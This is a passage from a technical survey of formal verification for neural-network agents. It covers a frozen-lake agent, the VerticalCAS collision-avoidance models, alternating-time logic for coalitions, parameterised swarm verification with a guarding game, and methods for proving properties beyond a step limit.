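4 & 5 & 6\\
7\ \text{(hole)} & 8 & 9\ \text{(goal)}
\end{array}$$

The agent may slip to either side of its chosen direction. Its network has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 32 nodes and four outputs, one for each direction. Akintunde and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. They checked two specifications for each $k$ from 1 to 10. The safety specification, AG^k safe, requires the agent to avoid both holes for $k$ steps. The arrival specification requires it to avoid them for $k-1$ steps and be on the goal tile at exactly step $k$. For every $k$, the agent satisfied the safety specification and failed the arrival specification.

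No network could pass, so the failure tells us nothing about this one. Whichever direction the agent picks on tile 1, at least one of the three possible moves is left or up, into the edge of the grid. If such a move leaves the agent in place, as is usual in this game, the agent stays on tile 1 forever along some path. AF^k goal would fail for the same reason, however large $k$ is.

The safety result depends on only a few of the network's choices. Tile 2 has a hole to its right, and the agent may fall in if it chooses right, up or down, so left is the only safe choice. On tiles 4, 6 and 8, the only safe direction is also directly away from the hole. The other three tiles that the agent can stand on have no hole beside them, so the check depends on at most four decisions. An engineer could also inspect these decisions by running the network on tiles 2, 4, 6 and 8.

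The safety result also holds beyond ten steps. Only seven tiles have no hole, and a shortest path into a hole would visit each of them at most once, so it would have at most seven steps. Safety for $k = 7$ therefore implies safety for ever. It also implies that the agent can reach the goal in four steps, by way of tile 5, if any slips on the ice are favourable.

The running times, in seconds, differ greatly between the two encodings. The compositional times are for solving one program at a time.

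| k | Safety, monolithic | Safety, compositional | Arrival, monolithic | Arrival, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 915 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| 9 | over an hour | 32.5 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | over an hour | 111 | 31.0 | 0.4 |

Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference in the safety checks to the bounds on the variables. Each compositional program fixes how the agent slips at every step, and there is only one initial state, so VenMAS could compute every later state exactly. In the safety checks, this let it discard every program without calling the solver.

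The monolithic program does not fix which way the agent slips. If the agent is on tile 5 and chooses down, it can end up on tile 4, 6 or 8. The program's bounds for the next state allow each of those three components to be anything from 0 to 1, so they include states in which the agent is on all three tiles at once, or on none. VenMAS passes these bounds through the network to get even looser bounds for the following step, and the solver has to rule out the impossible cases.

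### The aircraft model

VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system that gives a pilot one of nine instructions (*advisories*) every second. These range from "clear of conflict" to orders to climb or descend at a stated rate. The system has nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 nodes. The network for the previous advisory scores all nine advisories, and the pilot receives the one with the highest score.

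The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude $h$ in feet, the climb rate $v$ of the pilot's own aircraft in feet per second, the time τ in seconds until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated, and the previous advisory. If the pilot accelerates upwards at $a$, one second later

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v' = v + a, \qquad \tau' = \tau - 1.$$

The pilot keeps a constant climb rate while complying with the advisory. If the pilot is not complying, the environment chooses one of three accelerations. When the advisory is to climb, these are $g/4$, $7g/24$ and $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 feet per second squared.

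In the initial states, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, τ = 25, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The pilot's aircraft is descending towards the other at one of twelve rates from 19.5 to 43.5 feet per second. The specification, AX^k safe, requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation after exactly $k$ seconds.

### A counterexample step by step

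For $v = -22.5$ and $k = 3$, VenMAS found a violation. The system advises the pilot to climb at each step, and the pilot responds with the weakest permitted acceleration, $g/4 = 8.05$. Recomputing the run from the published equations gives these changes in altitude:

| Step | Climb rate before | Change in h | h after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22.5 | 22.5 − 4.025 = 18.475 | −110.525 |
| 2 | −14.45 | 14.45 − 4.025 = 10.425 | −100.1 |
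| 3 | −6.4 | 6.4 − 4.025 = 2.375 | −97.725 |

Akintunde and colleagues report this final value. In their earlier conference paper, they give −97.719, which these accelerations cannot produce from any permitted start. The three changes total 31.275 feet, so if the advisories and accelerations stay the same, every start from −131.275 upwards violates the specification at step 3.

The same calculation for four of the initial climb rates shows how long each aircraft stays too close. It assumes that the aircraft starts at −129, is told to climb at every step and always uses the weakest acceleration. Bold type marks the violations.

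| Initial climb rate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | −113.5 | −106.1 | −106.7 | −115.4 | −132.1 | −156.9 |
| −22.5 | −110.5 | −100.1 | **−97.7** | −103.4 | −117.1 | −138.9 |
| −25.5 | −107.5 | **−94.1** | **−88.7** | **−91.4** | −102.1 | −120.9 |
| −28.5 | −104.5 | **−88.1** | **−79.7** | **−79.4** | **−87.1** | −102.9 |

This agrees with the results published by Akintunde and colleagues, in which the aircraft stays safe throughout at −19.5 and at −28.5 spends four steps in the unsafe region before recovering.

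A violation of this specification is not itself a near collision, which the benchmark defines as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. The specification ignores τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, which is 22 seconds in the counterexample and still 15 seconds at $k = 10$. The checks therefore show whether the aircraft passes through the other's altitude band early in the encounter, but not whether a near collision occurs.

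### Why the faster method changed

On the aircraft model, the monolithic encoding was usually faster. The table gives the times in seconds for $k = 10$.

| Initial climb rate | Monolithic | Compositional, one at a time | Compositional, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 0.5 | 170 | 172 |
| −37.5 | 2.7 | 179 | 181 |
| −39 | 68 | 987 | 563 |
| −39.5 | 1,302 | 1,855 | 1,109 |
| −40 | 1,761 | 3,184 | 2,167 |
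| −40.5 | 1,552 | over an hour | 3,435 |
| −43.5 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |

The bounds explain this result too. Because the three accelerations lead to similar altitudes and climb rates, a range that covers all three successors is still narrow, unlike a range that covers three separate tiles. When the bounds leave only one possible previous advisory, VenMAS includes only one of the nine networks, which narrows the possible new advisories and accelerations. For most climb rates the bounds were still tight after ten steps, and the solver finished quickly. To prove the specification, the compositional method had to go through all 59,049 programs, even if each one was easy.

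Between −39 and −40.5, the initial states are probably close to the boundary between safe and unsafe ones. The bounds are looser there, and all the methods slow down.

The tables in Akintunde and colleagues' paper give little support to their conclusion that the parallel method offers "considerable advantages" over the sequential one when searching for counterexamples. The parallel method was clearly faster in only seven checks, all between −39 and −40.5 with $k$ at 9 or 10. In six of them it was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, and in the seventh it finished just within the hour while the sequential method did not. Elsewhere the two took about the same time, because VenMAS had discarded the programs or found a counterexample almost at once.

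The same claim appears in the conference paper, where the monolithic method was the slowest overall and the parallel one the fastest. There, parallel search sped up proofs but not the search for counterexamples. At −19.5 and $k = 6$, a proof took 797 seconds in parallel and 2,174 sequentially. At −22.5 and $k = 3$, finding a counterexample took 1.7 seconds in parallel and 1.0 sequentially, because the first program tried already had a solution.

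Better encodings reduced solving time far more than parallel search did. In the conference paper, the monolithic method failed to prove the case at −19.5 and $k = 6$ within two hours. In the journal paper, which used tighter bounds and a newer version of the solver, the same case took the method 0.18 seconds.

### Three accelerations instead of a range

A real pilot could choose any acceleration between $g/4$ and $g/3$. Akintunde and colleagues reduced the range to three values because their systems allow only finitely many successors. For the run at −22.5, we can work out what this leaves out. If the three accelerations are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the relative altitude after three steps is

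$$h_3 = h_0 + 67.5 - 2.5a_1 - 1.5a_2 - 0.5a_3.$$

Stronger acceleration always lowers $h_3$, which here increases separation. The weakest acceleration therefore gives the least separation, and the model includes it. As long as the advisories stay the same, no acceleration between the three values can give less separation.

A proof for three accelerations does not cover a run with an intermediate acceleration. Such an acceleration leads to a slightly different state, where the network may give the pilot different advice.

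The restriction was avoidable for this specification, whose only path quantifier is A. The acceleration $a$ enters the equations linearly, so the monolithic program could have treated it as a real variable between $g/4$ and $g/3$, like the rain in the tank.

Limiting the pilot to one acceleration can change the verdict. If the pilot always uses the middle value, $7g/24$, the run starting from −129 at −22.5 comes no closer than −102.8, and the violation disappears.

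Later runs of the benchmark confirm this. It entered an annual competition for verification tools in 2020, as described by Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*. Tools that could not handle all the accelerations efficiently were allowed to use only the middle one, or only the one that brings the aircraft closest together at each step. In the 2026 competition, reported by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, a tool called CORA gave these results over ten steps:

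| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| −25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| −28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

Each check took less than a quarter of a second because there was no branching. With the worst acceleration chosen at each step, CORA agrees with VenMAS on all four climb rates. This is still weaker than checking every combination of accelerations, because a choice that looks better now might lead to worse advice later.

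In 2020, the tool NNV classified all four climb rates as unsafe, even with the middle acceleration. For the climb rate of −19.5, this conflicts with the results from VenMAS and CORA and with the calculation above, so the NNV analysis may have used a different model or overestimated the reachable states.

### The model and the real aircraft

The proofs also depend on the assumption that the pilot responds to each advisory immediately. If the pilot took one second to react, the only safe climb rate in the tables, −19.5, would also become unsafe. The aircraft would descend 19.5 feet during the delay and, even with the strongest acceleration in the model, $g/3$, another 14.1 feet in the next second. It would then be within 100 feet of the other aircraft from every altitude in the initial set, whatever the network advised.

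Units are another possible source of error. Akintunde and colleagues give the rate in the order to climb as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. They presumably mean feet per minute, which would be 25 feet per second. The difference does not affect the runs in the tables, because the pilot has not yet reached either rate when the last acceleration begins, but it could matter over ten steps. A pilot who starts at −22.5 and accelerates at $g/4$ passes 25 feet per second after six steps and should then stop accelerating, but in a model that uses 1,500, the pilot would keep accelerating to the end.

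Some systems need further approximation before VenMAS can check them. In the 2020 competition, VenMAS proved in 29 seconds that a car with a neural cruise controller would not collide with the car ahead during 50 steps. Johnson and colleagues explain that VenMAS required benchmarks written for continuous time to be converted to discrete steps, with neural networks approximating the non-linear terms. The proof applies to the converted model, and extending it to the original would require a bound on the approximation error.

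The initial states also limit the aircraft results. They include every altitude between −133 and −129 feet but only twelve climb rates, so a proof for a climb rate of −19.5 does not apply to −20. The proofs also cover only the first ten seconds, not the remaining fifteen before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The lake has too few tiles for anything new to happen after step 7, but the aircraft's state is real-valued, so something new could still happen after ten seconds. Covering the rest of the encounter would require a longer check or an unbounded method, such as those of Hosseini and colleagues.

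## Bounded specifications for several and arbitrarily many agents

The systems that Akintunde and colleagues specified in bounded CTL each have one neural agent. In their aircraft model, the other aircraft flies level throughout. If both aircraft carry neural advisory systems, or if nobody knows in advance how many robots a swarm will have, the specification must also identify the agents it refers to.

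### Neural perception and programmed actions

In their paper on strategic abilities, which they presented in 2020, Akintunde and colleagues extend interpreted systems to agents with neural networks. In a *neural interpreted system*, an agent's local state has two parts. The *private state* holds ordinary data, and the *percept* is the latest output of the agent's network. Each step of the system works as follows:

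1. Every agent picks an action that its protocol permits in its local state, and so does the environment.
2. They all act at once. Programmed transition functions compute each agent's new private state and the environment's new state.
3. Each agent's network reads the agent's updated local state and the environment's new state, and outputs a new percept.

The network therefore only interprets the agent's surroundings, and conventional code determines which actions the agent may take in response. On the frozen lake, the network chose the action itself. Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a car in which a network interprets the camera images and a program then calculates the steering angle.

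The protocol can permit several actions, so branching now comes from the agents as well as the environment. If the environment and each of the $K$ agents have $b$ options, a state can have up to $b^{K+1}$ successors.

### What a group of agents can ensure

EF goal does not mean that any particular agent is able to reach the goal. To express ability, Alur and colleagues replace the path quantifiers A and E with a quantifier that names a set of agents, called a *coalition*. In their alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula

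$$\langle\!\langle \Gamma \rangle\!\rangle\,\mathrm{F}\,\text{goal}$$

means that the agents in Γ have a strategy that reaches the goal whatever everyone else does.

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor. They simultaneously move to the north or south side, and they can pass if they choose different sides.

| | Robot 2 goes north | Robot 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes north | blocked | pass |
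| Robot 1 goes south | pass | blocked |

EX pass is true because two of the four combinations let the robots pass. But $\langle\!\langle 1 \rangle\!\rangle \mathrm{X}\,\text{pass}$ is false because whichever side robot 1 picks, robot 2 may pick the same one. The two robots together can ensure that they pass, so $\langle\!\langle 1,2 \rangle\!\rangle \mathrm{X}\,\text{pass}$ is true. If robot 1 could also back into an alcove and leave the whole corridor free, it could ensure passing by itself, and $\langle\!\langle 1 \rangle\!\rangle \mathrm{X}\,\text{pass}$ would be true.

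CTL's quantifiers, E and A, are the two extreme cases of coalition quantifiers. E is for the coalition of all agents and the environment, while A is for the empty coalition, so the property must hold whatever the agents and the environment do.

ATL also has a dual quantifier, $[\![\Gamma]\!]$, for properties that the coalition $\Gamma$ cannot prevent. In the corridor, $[\![2]\!]\mathrm{X}\,\text{pass}$ is true because, whichever side robot 2 chooses, robot 1 has a choice that lets them pass. This is weaker than $\langle\!\langle 1 \rangle\!\rangle \mathrm{X}\,\text{pass}$, in which robot 1 must choose without knowing robot 2's choice.

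Alur and colleagues show the practical difference with a protocol that gives several processors access to shared memory. Its designers wanted to ensure that no processor is ever permanently shut out of a memory cell. An earlier verification had expressed this in CTL as AG(EF read ∧ EF write), which requires only that the processors can always cooperate to let processor $a$ read and write, a property Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". With $\langle\!\langle a \rangle\!\rangle\mathrm{F}$ in place of each EF, the formula requires that $a$ can get access even if the other processors do not cooperate.

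On finite models, this extra precision adds little computation. For ATL, each round of the labelling algorithm computes the states where the coalition has a joint action that leads into the current set whatever the other agents choose. The running time is still proportional to the size of the formula and the size of the model. However, this assumes that agents can see the complete state. Alur and colleagues prove that if agents see only part of the state and choose their actions based on what they have observed so far, checking ATL is undecidable in general.

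### Two aircraft with neural advisory systems

The bounded version of ATL that Akintunde and colleagues define is bounded CTL with new quantifiers:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \varphi\lor\varphi \mid \varphi\land\varphi \mid \langle\!\langle\Gamma\rangle\!\rangle \mathrm{X}^k\varphi \mid [\![\Gamma]\!]\mathrm{X}^k\varphi.$$

Here $p$ is a named proposition, which must correspond to a region that linear constraints can describe. As in bounded CTL, an operator with step count $k$ is equivalent to $k$ copies of the one-step operator.

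Akintunde and colleagues define strategies in a way that lets an agent's choices depend on information the agent doesn't have. A strategy formally depends only on the agent's local state, but it may permit several actions there, and the agent can pick a different one in each global state. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent cannot see which. In each of the two global states, some action opens the right door, so "the agent can ensure that it wins" is true, although a real agent could only guess. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies are "non-uniform", the standard term for this. A formula that is true under this definition may therefore describe a strategy that no agent could carry out.

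Akintunde and colleagues build constraints for $\langle\!\langle\Gamma\rangle\!\rangle \mathrm{X}\,\varphi$ by combining the rules for EX and AX. The solver chooses the coalition's joint action, and φ must hold after every reply by the other agents. For $[\![\Gamma]\!]\mathrm{X}\,\varphi$, the solver chooses the replies, and φ must hold at one successor for each of the coalition's joint actions. The single-agent coNP result for bounded safety may not carry over when the number of agents is part of the input, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with it. Akintunde and colleagues leave that question open.

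They tested the method on two aircraft, each with its own VerticalCAS. The networks are larger than in the one-agent model, with seven hidden layers of 45 nodes, and the second aircraft can now climb and descend. Each pilot has two possible accelerations at each step, so a state has up to four successors.

The first aircraft starts by descending at 5 feet per second and the second by climbing at the same rate. The altitude of the second relative to the first is within two feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90, so the aircraft are already less than 100 feet apart vertically, and the question is whether they can get clear. There are two specifications:

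$$\langle\!\langle \text{first} \rangle\!\rangle\,\mathrm{X}^k\,\text{safe} \qquad\text{and}\qquad [\![\text{second}]\!]\,\mathrm{X}^k\,\text{safe}.$$

The first means that one pilot can ensure separation at step $k$ whatever the other does, and the second means that the other pilot cannot prevent it. The first implies the second, as in the corridor example.

The verdicts depend on the starting altitude, and for $k = 1$ most of them follow from the aircraft's physical limits. Even with the strongest accelerations in the model, the relative altitude can change by at most 21.7 feet in the first second. Aircraft that start at −30, 10 or 50 feet cannot reach a separation of 100 feet in that time, so both specifications are false whatever the networks output.

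The table gives the running times in seconds for the first specification with the monolithic encoding.

| k | Start at −30 | Start at 10 | Start at 50 | Start at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.6 | 9.2 |

The compositional encoding finished no check with $k = 4$ within the hour, whether it ran its programs in parallel or one at a time, because its rules produce too many programs. For the first specification, the rules produce 4 programs at $k = 1$, 64 at $k = 2$, 16,384 at $k = 3$ and more than a billion at $k = 4$. The second specification needs only 128 programs at $k = 3$, and the encoding finished those checks from all four altitudes, taking 55 to 565 seconds in parallel.

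A pilot's local state in this model contains the aircraft's climb rate and the last advisory, but not the relative altitude. The generous definition of a strategy still lets the pilot choose a different acceleration for each altitude, so a "true" verdict applies to a pilot who can see the other aircraft.

### Specifications for every number of agents

Both aircraft in that model are listed by name, but verifying a swarm requires a result for any number of robots, and checking each size separately would never end. Kouvaros points out that this problem is undecidable in general, even for agents without neural networks. For many restricted classes of programmed agents, he and others had found a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that checking all systems up to that size settles the question for larger ones. Their tool MCMAS-P used cutoffs to verify gathering and foraging algorithms for robot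 swarms. In 2023 Kouvaros still listed verifying unlimited numbers of neural agents as future work.

Kouvaros and colleagues supplied it the following year. They start from an *agent template*, a single description of a neural agent with one initial state. The system of size $n$ consists of $n$ copies of the template and an environment. An agent's next private state depends on its own local state and action, the environment's action, and the *set* of actions that all the agents performed. The next state can depend on whether any agent guarded the colony, but not on which agents did or how many, so the model cannot represent a door that opens only if at least two robots push it.

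Their specification language, indexed bounded CTL, has atoms of the form $(p, v)$, where $p$ is a property of one agent's local state and $v$ is a variable that stands for an agent. If "out" means that a robot is outside a doorway, then

$$\forall v_1\,\forall v_2:\ \mathrm{AX}^5\big((\text{out}, v_1) \lor (\text{out}, v_2)\big)$$

means that five steps from now no two robots are inside together. It does not mention how many robots there are, so the same formula applies to a system of any size with at least two robots. The *parameterised verification problem* is to determine whether such a formula is true at every size from $m$ upwards, where $m$ is the number of variables.

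The published definition lets $v_1$ and $v_2$ stand for the same agent. On that reading, the example would forbid any robot from being inside, so the variables must stand for different agents. All the agents are copies and start in the same state, so all pairs are equivalent, and checking the formula for agents 1 and 2 is enough.

Kouvaros and colleagues further require that, after the quantifiers over agents, a formula contain only A (a *universal* formula) or only E (an *existential* one). This excludes recoverability, AG^k EF^m home, which contains both.

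### Recording which states are occupied

With two variables, only agents 1 and 2 appear in the formula. The other agents' actions affect these two, but the effect depends only on which actions occur. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore replace all the others with one *zero-one agent*, whose state is the set of local states that at least one of them occupies. It is called "zero-one" because its state shows only whether each local state is occupied by no agents or by at least one.

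Suppose an agent's local state is its health, which starts at 3 for every agent. Guarding lowers it by 2, and resting raises it by 1 as long as somebody guards. The zero-one agent starts in the state {3}. If some agents guard and the others rest, the zero-one agent's next state is {1, 4}. A group of five with one guard and a group of 500 with 200 guards both lead to {1, 4}.

At each step, agents in the same local state may perform the same action or different ones. The zero-one agent's action records every combination of local state and action that occurs. For example, from {1, 4}, some agents with health 4 might guard while all the others rest. The guards drop to 2, the agents with health 1 rise to 2, and the remaining agents stay at the maximum of 4, which gives {2, 4}. The neural network is applied to every local state in the set, so the zero-one agent's percept is a set of percepts.

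The *abstract system* consists of $m$ ordinary agents, the zero-one agent and the environment. Its size does not depend on how many agents the zero-one agent represents, but it can grow exponentially with the number of local states in the template, because the number of non-empty sets of local states does. For example, a template with five local states has 31 such sets.

The abstraction may also allow more than any one colony can do. If guarding were fatal, the zero-one agent could lose a guard at every step forever without running out of agents, but a colony of 20 would have none left after 20 steps. The step limit helps because a large enough colony can do whatever the abstract system can for $k$ steps.

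### From one abstract system to all sizes

Kouvaros and colleagues make the comparison precise with *bounded simulation*. One system simulates another up to $b$ steps if it can match every move of the other, $b$ times in a row, and the atoms true in the other's states are also true in the matching states. If a universal formula of depth at most $b$ is true in the simulating system, it is also true in the simulated one, which has no additional behaviour that could violate it. Existential formulas of depth at most $b$ carry over from the simulated system to the simulating one.

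They prove three relationships:

- The abstract system simulates every system with more than $m$ agents, for any number of steps.
- For each step limit, some system with finitely many agents simulates the abstract one.
- A larger system simulates every smaller one.

The third holds because an extra agent can start in the same state as an existing agent and copy all its actions. The set of actions stays the same, so the extra agent doesn't affect the others.

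For a universal formula, the published procedure checks the abstract system and the system with exactly $m$ agents. The formula is true at every size if and only if it is true in both. For an existential formula, the procedure finds the smallest $n$ for which the system with $n$ agents simulates the abstract system up to the depth of the formula, then checks the system at every size from $m$ to $n$.

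The third relationship makes some of these checks unnecessary. If a universal formula is true in the abstract system, it is true with $m + 1$ agents and therefore also with $m$. If an existential formula is true with $m$ agents, it is true at every larger size, so one check with $m$ agents shows whether it always holds. Larger sizes matter when the formula fails with $m$ agents and one wants to know how many agents would make it true.

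That number is an *emergence threshold*, meaning that the formula is true at that size and at every larger size. The idea comes from swarms, where a task such as foraging may need a minimum number of robots. If an existential formula is false at size $n$, it has no threshold, because the system of size $n$ can match anything a larger system does in the first $k$ steps.

In this model, each extra agent adds possible behaviour and removes none, so adding agents can never make a false universal formula (one about all runs) true. Such a formula either holds at every swarm size or fails from some size onwards.

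### The guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the procedures on a game about a colony that needs guards. Each agent has a health between 0 and 4 and starts at 3. At each step an agent guards or rests:

- Guarding costs 2 points.
- Resting gains 1 point if somebody is guarding.
- Resting costs 3 points if nobody is.

An agent with no health left has permanently expired. Every agent needs a guard, but each does better if another agent is the guard.

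The agent's network takes the agent's health as input and has two hidden layers of four nodes each. The agent's percept determines whether it can choose between guarding and resting or can only rest. Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in games with four agents that all used it, and chose rewards that reflected the conflict between individual and collective interests.

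The existential specification is that some run leaves two given agents alive after $k$ steps:

$$\forall v_1\,\forall v_2:\ \mathrm{EX}^k\big((\text{alive}, v_1) \land (\text{alive}, v_2)\big).$$

VenMAS checked the specification on colonies of different sizes. The table gives the time each check took in seconds, in bold where the specification was false.

| Agents | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
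|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | **1.46** | **5.49** | **61.5** |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.7 | 95.8 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.6 | over an hour | over an hour |

Two agents can both survive two steps but not three. For $k$ from 3 to 5, three agents are enough for a run on which two of them survive, so the emergence threshold is 3. The procedure needs only the first two rows. Kouvaros and colleagues included the other rows to show how much computation it takes to check larger colonies directly.

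Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, write that this cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. The times in the table mostly fit this, although at $k = 5$ the check for three agents took about 30 times as long as the check for four. Because the specification uses E, the constraints may have to describe the whole tree of possibilities, and a state has up to 64 successors when six agents can each guard or rest.

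The failure with two agents follows from the rules of the game, whatever the network has learned. Exactly one agent must guard on the first step. If neither does, both drop to 0, and if both do, they drop to 1 and cannot both survive another step. After one agent guards, the two have 1 and 4 points. The one with 4 has to guard next, which leaves both at 2. On the third step, any agent that guards drops to 0, and if neither guards, both drop to 0.

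Three agents can take turns:

| Step | Who guards | Health afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 3 | 4, 4, 1 |
| 2 | agent 1 | 2, 4, 2 |
| 3 | agent 2 | 3, 2, 3 |
| 4 | agent 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | agent 3 | 2, 4, 2 |

After step 5 every agent has the same health as after step 2, so the rotation can repeat forever and all three agents survive. The rotation requires the network to allow guarding at health 3 and 4. The positive result for two agents at $k = 2$ shows that the trained network allows it at 4. If the network also allows guarding at 3, the threshold is 3 for every $k$ above 2, not only for the values in the table.

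The universal specification requires all $m$ given agents to be alive after $k$ steps on every run. Kouvaros and colleagues checked it in the abstract system for $m = 2$ and $m = 3$, and it already fails at $k = 1$. Every agent starts with permission to guard or rest, and if they all rest, they all drop from 3 to 0. No trained network could have prevented this, because the initial percept is part of the template. Expired agents never recover, so the specification also fails for every larger $k$.

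The solver still took a long time to confirm some of these failures. With $m = 3$ it took 1.75 seconds at $k = 1$, 43 seconds at $k = 4$ and 37 minutes at $k = 5$. It timed out at $k = 3$ and $k = 6$ for both values of $m$.

### What the threshold means for the agents

An emergence threshold for an existential formula guarantees only a possibility. With three agents there is a run on which two of them survive, but all three have to cooperate to produce it. ATL can ask whether agents 1 and 2 are able to keep themselves alive for three steps whatever the others do:

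$$\langle\!\langle 1,2 \rangle\!\rangle\,\mathrm{X}^3\big((\text{alive},1) \land (\text{alive},2)\big).$$

This is false in a colony of any size, because the others may all rest at every step, which leaves agents 1 and 2 in the same position as a colony of two. Adding agents creates a run on which the two survive, but they still have no strategy that ensures it. Kouvaros and colleagues leave to future work the strategic properties of arbitrarily many neural agents and systems in which agents act one at a time.

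The experiment is only a small test of how the method handles neural networks. The network's only input is a health level with five possible values, so running it five times would give its complete behaviour. A conventional model checker for finite systems could then check the game without any constraints for ReLU nodes. The theory allows networks that read real-valued states, but the guarding game does not show how far the procedures scale for such networks. From a single starting state, agents with two actions can reach up to $2^k$ different local states in $k$ steps, even if each joint action has only one result. The zero-one agent has to keep track of all these states.

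The agents must also be identical. A colony in which some agents have a different network, or start with different health, needs more than one template. Kouvaros describes earlier methods for swarms with several roles, but those cover only programmed agents. Both neural models use feed-forward networks. Hosseini and colleagues have since verified multi-agent systems whose networks keep a memory between steps, but for a known number of agents and with LTL instead of bounded CTL.

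## Proving properties beyond the step limit, and other temporal logics

AG^k safe does not cover step $k+1$, however large $k$ is. A guarantee for all time needs a different kind of proof, which a solver can still check in finitely many steps.

### Inductive invariants

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no transition leaves. The system therefore never leaves the set, so any property that holds at every state in the set always holds.

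In the tank, the levels up to 1.5 metres form an inductive invariant. This set contains the initial levels, from 0 to 1. From any level, the agent drains the water to at most 1 metre and the rain adds at most half a metre, so the next level is at most 1.5. Every level in the set is below 1.6, which proves AG((1) < 1.6). The argument involves only one step, and a solver can confirm it by maximising the next level over all current levels up to 1.5. The maximum is 1.5, so no transition leaves the set.

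A requirement can hold forever without describing an invariant. For example, if the system whose level doubles at each step, up to a maximum of 1, starts at exactly 0, it stays there, so AG((1) < 0.9) is true. But the set of levels below 0.9 is not an invariant, because it contains 0.5, which leads to 1. The system never reaches 0.5, but a one-step check doesn't take that into account. The proof needs a smaller set, such as the one that contains only 0.

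Hosseini and colleagues search for suitable sets in two ways. One search starts from the initial states and adds successors until a step produces nothing new. In the tank, levels from 0 to 1 lead to levels from 0 to 1.5, which lead only to levels in that range, so the search stops. The other search starts from every state the model allows, reachable or not, and moves them forward until every resulting state meets the requirement. If the tank is 10 metres deep, one step is enough, because every level from 0 to 10 leads to a level of at most 1.5. The program also has to check the states the system can reach before then.

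Either search can run forever. If a level starts at 0 and doubles at each step, the search from all states makes no progress, because the levels from 0 to 1 lead back to the same range. The search from the initial states never ends for a number that starts at 1 and halves at each step, since every step produces a new value. In a system that contains both, neither search proves that the level stays below 0.9, although the invariant "the level is 0" proves it.

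A better search cannot succeed on every system, because some safe systems have no invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If every safe system had one, a program could try all such sets of inequalities one by one while also searching for a violation, and one of the two searches would eventually succeed. The program would therefore decide safety, which is an undecidable problem.

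### Lassos

A *lasso* is a finite run that returns to an earlier state. Repeating the loop forever gives an infinite run, such as the one in which robot 1 waits forever.

Raising the step limit never establishes that the tank violates AF((1) > 1.2), but a one-step lasso, a path that loops back to an earlier state, does. If the weather stays dry, a level of 0.8 is followed by 0.8, so the level can stay there forever without exceeding 1.2. To find this loop, the solver needs the constraints for one step and an equation that makes the new level equal the old one.

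In a finite model, every violation of AF has a lasso (a path that ends in a cycle) as a counterexample, but a real-valued run may never repeat a state. For example, a number that starts at 1 and halves at each step violates AF((1) < 0) without ever repeating a value. An invariant proves this violation, since the number always stays between 0 and 1 and so is never negative.

The table, which follows Hosseini and colleagues, shows which results each method can establish for "always p" and "eventually p". A method may end without an answer even where its entry is "yes".

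| Method | Prove "always p" | Refute "always p" | Prove "eventually p" | Refute "eventually p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fixed number of steps | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

### Verifying agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues apply these methods to systems with several neural agents, each of which may observe only part of the environment. An agent's recurrent network reads the current observation and the numbers it stored at the previous step, then outputs an action and new numbers to store. These stored numbers are part of the system's state, so a lasso must return them to their earlier values too.

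The specifications are in *LTL over the reals*, which is LTL with linear inequalities as atoms. The atoms are non-strict, such as (1) ≤ 2, and the program checks each atom by maximising its left-hand side.

The program first tries *bound propagation through time*, a fast method that computes a lowest and a highest value for each quantity at each step. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with a small recurrent network:

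$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and may change at each step. The first inner ReLU is then between 0 and 1, and the second is between 0 and 2. If we treat them separately, $z$ can grow by 1 at each step, so its upper bounds at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3. These bounds prove that $z$ is at most 2 at step 2, but not at step 3. However, both ReLUs use the same inputs, and the first is never larger than the second, so $z$ always stays at 0.

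When the bounds are too wide, the program switches to *recursive MILP*, which is exact. This method adds one more copy of the agents and environment to the constraints for $t-1$ steps, so the number of variables grows only linearly with $t$.

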